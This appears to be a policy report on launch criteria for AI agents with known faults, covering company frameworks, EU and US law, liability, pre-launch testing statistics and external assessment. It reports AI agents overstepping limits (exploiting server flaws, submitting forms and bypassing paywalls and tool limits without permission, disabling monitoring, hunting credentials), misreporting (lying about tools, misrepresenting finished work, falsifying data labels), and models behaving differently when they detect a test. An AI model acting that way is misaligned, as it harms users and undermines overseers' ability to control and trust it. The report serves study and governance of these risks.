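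Some evidence suggests that ordinary faults can block a launch. After withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025, OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems block releases. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of behaviour tests, not a capability threshold. Neither case gives users a standard they could apply to the next agent.

Anthropic now publishes some of these faults separately. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world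 effects.

All four are scope violations or close to it, and none is catastrophic. Publishing them helps outsiders judge how Claude behaves, but a company could publish such a list and still launch its next model with the same tendencies. A blocking criterion would have to state in advance what is acceptable, such as how often a model may submit a form without permission, and who must approve an exception.

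Ordinary faults are also closer to catastrophes than the frameworks imply. An agent that works around a paywall shows the same disregard for limits that would be dangerous in a more capable model. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this by counting evidence of deception against the claim that a model is aligned, but that evidence has no effect unless the model has High capability.

### Elastic terms and interested judges

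*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. In the December 2025 version, scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices in all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate, specify thresholds for pausing development, or look systematically for unknown risks.

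The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework. Because the criteria reward numerical limits, the study can't by itself show that such limits would work for AI. It still shows that the frameworks fall well short of the standards of older industries, and the 52% figure suggests that companies could improve a lot just by copying each other.

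Anthropic's record of changes shows how a company can loosen vague or demanding requirements over time. In 2024 it replaced a sixfold safety buffer in its testing with a more general requirement. In May 2025, eight days before putting its next security standard into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that standard had to stop. It also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the July version, even if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, a model crosses the threshold only if the overall pace of progress also doubles or models can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost.

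Anthropic gave reasons for each of these changes, and some are persuasive. For example, it argued that insider theft contributed little to the biological risk because an attacker was more likely to get past the safeguards on the public product. But Anthropic benefits from looser rules, and it also decided whether its reasons were good enough.

The companies reply that fixed numbers would be false precision. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the exact buffer a model needs, and it now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because new abilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues had similar doubts about estimating the risk of rare disasters.

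That is a good argument against a rule such as "no more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe", since nobody could check whether a model complied, but it is weaker against numerical limits on things a company can count or time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts is precise, and it requires staff to pause unless they can show that nothing is wrong. A launch rule could similarly set a fixed limit on serious scope violations in a fixed set of tests and require a delay whenever the result is unclear. The limit would have to be strict enough to help, as xAI's limit on dishonesty shows.

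Flexible rules would also be less worrying if someone outside the company applied them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring under conflict-of-interest rules. Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version has significant redactions. The reviewers may criticise the company publicly, but they can't stop a launch.

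OpenAI has proposed common safety thresholds for all leading developers, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Anthropic goes further on who should judge, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, the chief executives of both companies have the final say on most launches.

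## What does the law require of a developer that knows of a weakness?

Some laws could stop a product before its launch, and others let injured people or governments sue afterwards. As of December 2026, few laws of the first kind bind AI developers, so most of the legal pressure to hold back a faulty agent comes from the threat of a lawsuit.

### Before launch in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a launch criterion that covers ordinary faults as well as catastrophic ones. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify its known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them as far as technically feasible. The provider must then judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The procedure resembles the one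 for medical devices and likewise gives no figure for acceptable risk. For most high-risk systems, the provider certifies its own compliance.

Article 20 covers faults discovered later. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley. The high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in other products from 2 August 2028, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm. The regulation also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Nobody may sell a system in the EU that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without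 their explicit consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Article 9 will not apply to many agents even in 2027, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The list of high-risk purposes includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not email. If a law firm bought the hypothetical email agent and used it to reject job applicants, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties.

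EU law already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

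A company that signs the code agrees to define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk in advance, and to apply them with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with development, release or use until it has made the risk acceptable, and it may have to restrict or recall a model already on the market. These commitments are firmer than most of the companies' own frameworks. An OpenAI chief executive who overruled the Safety Advisory Group would still need to show the EU's AI Office how the risk met the criteria.

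However, each company writes those criteria itself. The code also concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Lost files and misdirected emails would not normally fall under any of these.

### Before launch in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires large frontier developers, defined as companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). They must also publish a report when they launch a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1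 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company choose them. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises a lot and delivers most of it is therefore at greater legal risk than one that promises little. Vague promises are also hard to enforce, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk when OpenAI has never published a figure. Fortune (2026) reported an early dispute in which a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, and OpenAI disputed the claim.

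New York came closer to restricting launches by law. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed to remove that prohibition, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The replacement text from the New York State Senate replaces the law's original article with one focused on transparency and reporting.

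Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists the final maximums as $1 million and $3 million.

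Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The words "unreasonable risk" do lack specificity on their own, but American car law has used them since the 1960s, and judges gave them a usable meaning in cases about broken wheels and steering arms. New York could have kept the ban and had a regulator define it. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, but the department would have trouble restoring a ban that lawmakers deliberately removed.

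The California and New York legislatures both wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. In each law, those words are in a statement of intent and create no duty (California's law is reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### How American courts judge a known fault

After an injury, the developer's own framework matters less. Most American product liability law is state law made by judges, and an injured person's lawyer would usually argue that the design was defective, the warnings were inadequate, or the developer was negligent.

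Many states judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Under the version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential 1998 summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person normally has to show that the alternative existed. In California, however, once the injured person proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

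British law would probably require the email agent's one-hour delay on messages and deletions, even though the delay costs more than the harm it prevents. An American court that weighed the cost against the harm would not require it. If the developer could instead hold only messages to people the user has never written to, spending $2 million to prevent $4 million of harm, that would be a reasonable alternative design, and an agent without it could well be defective.

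A system card can prove that a safer design was available. OpenAI's card for Astra, for example, shows that a confirmation policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions. If a similar agent without such a policy injured someone by ordering the wrong medicine, that person's lawyer would have the developer's own figures on how well the policy worked. A design claim is harder to bring over a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. The lawyer might then argue that the safer alternative was to give the agent fewer permissions.

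Negligence depends on the developer's conduct. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for it, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. A developer that has measured a fault has already estimated that probability, which makes it harder to claim that the danger was too remote to consider. Following industry practice is only a partial defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that tugboat owners should have equipped their boats with working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few owners did, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

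Courts have not resolved whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of a teenage user, but the ruling came early in the case, which later settled.

A larger gap for agents is that American product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage. A user whose agent pays a fraudster usually has to rely on the contract the developer wrote for its users.

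### Europe's new liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have to write it into their own law.

A claimant doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers some losses that American product liability usually doesn't:

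| Harm done by an agent | US product liability | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Covered | Covered |
| Deleted family photographs | Doubtful | Covered |
| Deleted business records | Doubtful | Not covered |
| Money sent to a fraudster | Usually not covered | Not covered |
| Medical results sent to a stranger | Usually not covered | Not covered unless it causes other damage, such as psychological injury |

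Other law, such as data protection law, may cover the last of these.

If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include internal test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, so a breach of Article 9 could eventually help an injured person win damages.

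A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer can't use that defence if it listed the fault in its system card, or if available tests would have found the fault but it never looked. The manufacturer also remains responsible for updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, while the software is under its control. It can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

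### The system card as warning and as evidence

Publishing a weakness helps a developer in court if it works as a warning. An adequate warning has to reach the people who need it in a form they can act on. A bank's technology department may read a system card and restrict the agent's access to accounts, and the developer could reasonably say it had warned the bank. A person who installs the same agent on a phone will probably never open the card. For that person, a message displayed just before the agent sends money would be a much better warning.

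Under the *Restatement*, even a good warning isn't enough if it leaves a significant risk that the manufacturer could reasonably design out. Under the European directive, too, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning also doesn't protect people who never used the product, such as the woman in hiding.

Plaintiffs can use the same publication to prove that harm was foreseeable. After OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, it said the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit, quotes that statement and alleges that OpenAI knew the product was dangerous and compressed months of safety testing into a week. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Florida's complaint quotes the statement too.

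American evidence law partly protects companies that repair their products. Under the federal rule, and similar rules in many states, a claimant generally can't use a later repair to prove that the product was defective or the company negligent. Without this protection, companies might leave dangerous products unrepaired for fear that a repair would be used against them. But many courts still admit the company's own analysis of what went wrong. A court might therefore exclude evidence that OpenAI withdrew the update but admit the company's explanation of what went wrong.

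Developers also learn of weaknesses after launch. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI called her report about a dangerous user "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If she can prove this, OpenAI will have acknowledged and ignored a specific warning, which is worse for a defendant than having made a general statement that its model sometimes encourages delusions.

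### What the states allege

State governments can sue for deception under existing consumer protection law, without an injured client, and seek penalties and court orders. Ten states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, largely under this kind of law. The claims below are allegations.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that the July break-in at Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). The case therefore concerns testing more than a product launch. The state alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its released models but deliberately leaves them out during experiments and training. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation and an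 order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

California's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing the company's October report that its agents had disabled monitoring and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. According to Smalley, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but refused to provide details of every incident it knew about.

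OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. It says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A problem shared across laboratories would be a good reason for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's own precautions were reasonable.

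Eight other states sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". That second point is a reasonable answer to a claim about design, but a weaker answer to a claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about the imperfections.

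Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). On 28 September, the state asked a state court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. In the motion, Florida notes that OpenAI has publicly endorsed being restrained and has asked the government to "tie them to the mast" (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI responded that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the entire industry (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

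Florida is asking a judge to impose a stricter restriction than the launch ban that New York's legislature removed. Xinhua reports that some of the eight states' demands would similarly restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted either request would have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail or an adequate demonstration of alignment, and no American statute sets a standard for either.

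### Does liability discourage testing and disclosure?

If a fault that a developer finds and publishes can be used as evidence against it, its lawyers may advise it to test and publish less. California's complaint partly supports this concern, because the state would have had less to quote from a developer that had published fewer reports.

Congress has accepted a version of the argument in road safety. States had to list their dangerous junctions to get federal money to fix them, and they worried that crash victims would use the lists in court. A federal law now keeps such safety surveys out of lawsuits for damages. The drawback is that an injured driver may be unable to prove that the state knew a junction was dangerous.

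Ignorance of a weakness is a poor defence for an AI developer. American courts expect a manufacturer to have an expert's knowledge of its product and to test it accordingly, and under the European directive the test is what anyone could have discovered. A developer that skips a standard test for scope violations may still be liable, and will have lost the chance to fix the fault. Hiding a result is even riskier, because a court can order the company to hand over its internal records. GM would have been easier to defend if it had reported its ignition switch fault in 2005.

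The objection is stronger for new kinds of weakness. Nobody would have blamed OpenAI for failing to measure how often Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test, because few companies measured it. Such research is voluntary, and the fear of lawsuits could plausibly stop it.

Compulsory disclosure solves part of the problem, because a company gains nothing by staying silent if its competitors must publish the same results. Confidential reporting can also help. US pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA-run system usually avoid a penalty, and SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law. Full immunity for any fault listed in a system card would go too far, because a developer could then launch an agent that it knew would injure people and owe them nothing.

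A developer can also protect itself by publishing more than the fault. If the card for the email agent gives only an error rate, it proves little except that the developer knew of the fault. The developer would be in a better position if it had recorded before launch what limit it set, which safeguards it considered, and why it rejected the ones it left out. A court applying the risk-utility test would ask about these decisions, and an explanation written before anyone was hurt is more credible than one written for trial. The explanation would still have to be good, because records showing that the developer rejected a $2 million safeguard that would have prevented $4 million of harm will help the other side.

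## Can tests before launch show that a weakness is rare enough?

A developer that has set a limit on failures before launch must also show that its agent meets it. To do that, the developer needs to know how often the agent will fail in use and how bad those failures will be. A test counts only the failures that somebody noticed in a sample of tasks. Estimating the real failure rate from that count takes a little statistics and some assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

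### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests an agent on n tasks and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up. If the agent fails each task with probability p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can work out how large p would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

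Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The rule of three uses this value as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, since an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. At a dollar per trial, that would cost $300,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. Showing a rate below 1 in a billion, the figure aviation uses for catastrophic failures, would cost $3 billion.

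One failure during the test raises the requirement from 300,000 trials to about 474,000, and two failures raise it to about 630,000. Even an agent that averages one failure in 200,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure.

The developer can then adjust the agent and try again, but it has to restart the count because the earlier trials were of a different agent. It should not keep rerunning the test until the agent passes, because an agent exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time and so has a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty attempts.

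### How agents break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they have the same mix of tasks as real use, and that somebody notices every failure.

Repeating a task can tell a developer less than testing a new one. A developer could reach 300,000 trials by running 300 tasks a thousand times each. But if the agent always emailed the wrong person when two contacts shared a name, and never did otherwise, the repeats would add nothing. The developer would have learned about only 300 situations, so the upper bound would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000.

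Test tasks also differ from real ones. Many of OpenAI's safety tests use conversations that earlier models handled badly, so they overstate the ordinary failure rate. Tests can also understate it if they leave out a common situation. For example, OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *長時間稼働モデル時代の安全性とアラインメント* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

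Missed failures weaken the result too. If the grader, which is usually another AI model, catches only 60% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures is 5/n instead of 3/n. The developer then needs 500,000 such trials instead of 300,000 to show that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The developer can estimate the grader's detection rate by planting known failures and counting how many it finds, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

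Kinds of failure that nobody has defined are even harder to count. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 chat responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses. The rule of three would have given a limit of about 1 in 233,000.

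A developer that knows what triggers a fault can test for it much more efficiently. Suppose one email in a thousand goes to someone who shares a name with another contact. If the agent gets 3,000 such emails right, its error rate on them is probably below 1 in 1,000, which would mean this fault affects fewer than 1 in a million emails overall. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest testing for rare and severe failures by oversampling the situations likely to cause them, then correcting for the bias.

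Oversampling doesn't help with triggers that nobody has thought of. For the worst harms, the developer needs protection that works however often the model fails, such as a spending limit enforced by the bank.

### Better than the last model

Developers more often show that a new model is better than the old one, which can take far fewer trials. In one test of Astra, OpenAI started each run just after the agent had hit a barrier in an office task, such as an access-denied message, and counted how often the agent tried to get around it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. About thirty runs of each model would usually be enough to confirm a gap that wide. Comparing models also cancels out some errors in the test, because an overly strict grader will mark down both.

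The 19% figure doesn't predict how often Astra will ignore barriers in real use, since OpenAI ran the test without the product's other safeguards and mostly in low-stakes situations. The improvement over its predecessor also doesn't show that Astra's behaviour is acceptable, because an agent that ignores one warning in five may still be unfit to run a company's payroll.

A better agent tends to get more work, so total failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. Each failure may also do more damage, because people trust a better agent with more important tasks. An improvement over the last model therefore supports a launch only if the last model's risk was acceptable and people will use the new one in much the same way, and developers seldom try to show either.

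### Replaying real tasks

Deployment simulation is meant to measure the failure rate directly. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, removes the last response from each, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counts the bad responses. If people keep using the product the same way, the rate in the sample should be close to the rate after launch.

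OpenAI used this method when it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees with Astra. Both Sol and Astra continued each task from the same point. An unreleased agent acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. That model could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a judge model pairs of real and simulated continuations. The judge mistook Astra's simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

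On the monitor's scale from 0 to 4, Astra received 34 serious flags (level 3 or above) and Sol received 73. Astra also received flags at levels 1 and 2 on fewer tasks, 13.6% compared with 19.5%. Although Astra improved on Sol overall, it searched for passwords and other credentials more often, which the overall figures don't show.

Neither model received a level 4 flag, which is for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, zero flags in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, or 55 per million. This is reassuring about everyday behaviour, but it is weak evidence that such serious behaviour is rare enough.

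OpenAI has tested the accuracy of such forecasts mainly on chat. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2, then compared the forecasts with real use. They finished the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the data on its real use. The table shows five of the results, as rates per 100,000 responses.

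| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while presenting it as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple was accurate, and a developer that saw it before launch could have investigated. The forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator use were wrong even about the direction of change, and the calculator forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

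In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast of a behaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one. Simulation was more useful for behaviours that changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know before launch which those will be.

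Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. A developer using this method should therefore look for a forecast no more than a fifth of its limit, though even that margin would not have covered the calculator error. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. That is encouraging, because fixing a simulator is easier than predicting how customers will behave.

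The evidence for coding agents is thinner. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. This tested the simulator but did not test a forecast for a new model. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of its Astra forecast with Astra's later behaviour.

Replaying old conversations also reveals little about very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but the hypothetical email agent, which handles 10 million tasks a day, would produce about one a day.

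### When the model recognises a test

Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish testing from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly. An agent with this ability could pass its tests and still misbehave after launch. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only 30,000 of its 300,000 clean trials would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

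Models can recognise most conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulations that replayed real conversations. Replaying real conversations therefore makes tests much harder for models to recognise, at least in chat.

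Some experiments suggest that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers increased it. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may be careless in surroundings that seem fake. This is one reason the UK AI Security Institute's results for Astra are hard to interpret.

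Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks partly address this concern. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on those tasks, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

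OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. It discusses two limitations of these tests, which are that models may recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and that the results may not hold in other settings. A fixed test cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to include, and a good score does not show whether the model would behave as well if it thought the situation was real. OpenAI says its other methods, such as monitoring and audits, also have limitations.

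### When oversight gets weaker

A monitor is a safeguard after launch, but before launch it also helps measure how often a model misbehaves. If it flags a new model less often than the old one, the new model may be behaving better, or the monitor may be missing more misbehavior.

Both could be true of Astra. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed tasks by having a monitor read the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's. Astra received 47% as many serious flags as Sol, so the whole improvement would disappear if the monitor's catch rate for serious misbehaviour were also only 47% as high for Astra as for Sol. A gap that large seems unlikely for obviously destructive actions, which OpenAI expects monitors to catch without seeing the reasoning. It is more plausible for subtle misbehaviour that looks like an honest mistake.

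OpenAI relied on its behaviour tests when it decided to launch anyway, because it considers the model's own alignment the main protection and monitoring an extra layer. That priority is reasonable, but the argument is partly circular because some of the evidence for better alignment came from the kind of monitoring that had become less reliable. Tests that score the agent's actions directly, such as whether it made an unauthorised payment, are stronger evidence because they don't depend on reading its reasoning.

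OpenAI promises in the system card that it won't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. That would be a useful blocking criterion if OpenAI said what the limit was. It could, for example, require its monitors to catch a fixed share of planted failures before any launch, and treat a lower share as a failed test even if the model had received no flags.

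### What outside assessors can add

Outside organisations also test models before launch, but usually with little time. Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In that time it ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 runs, or 0.17%. But Apollo covered only six test environments, so it learned a lot about only a few situations. It also couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* argues that independent evaluators generally lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

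Outsiders also lack data. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence comes from private conversations, which companies usually can't share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. With WildChat, an outsider could also correctly predict which of two models would behave better in 64% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing. Outsiders can therefore do a rough check, but a less accurate one than the company can do with its own data.

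Testing the finished model misses much of the risk, because harm also depends on how the company uses and controls the model internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) proposes giving assessors access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. They would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should also review how a developer trained its model. They could inspect confidential material and publish only their conclusion.

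OpenAI is piloting a modest form of embedded assessment. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how staff from Transluce, an AI research organisation, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). This could be more valuable than another quick test of a finished model, because a flaw in OpenAI's own tests would affect every launch that relies on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

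Continuous access also suits the pace of releases. Within four weeks of launching Astra, OpenAI had added two smaller models and a set of always-on agents to the same system card. An assessor who started from scratch with each model would always be behind, but one already inside the company could follow a known weakness from one version to the next. A quarterly report could still arrive after several launches, so urgent findings need to reach decision-makers sooner.

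None of this gives an assessor the power to stop a launch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement a company's internal safety processes and governance but don't replace them. At OpenAI, an assessor with bad news has to persuade the chief executive or the board committee, or publish and hope the criticism has an effect. GovAI calls for clear ways to escalate a serious finding, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include a process for resolving disputes. A company could go further and promise to delay any launch while a serious finding is unresolved, unless its board publishes the reasons for going ahead.

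## Why are browser agents sold although prompt injection is unsolved?

The developers of browser agents have themselves disclosed the main weakness of these products, which is prompt injection. A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and fills in forms in a person's browser, often in accounts where that person is signed in. If an attacker has planted instructions in a page or an email, the agent may obey them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity all launched browser agents in 2025 without having solved this problem.

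### Why developers can't patch it like an ordinary bug

An ordinary program can keep its commands apart from its data. Early websites often failed to do this, so a visitor who typed a database command into a search box could sometimes get the database to run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

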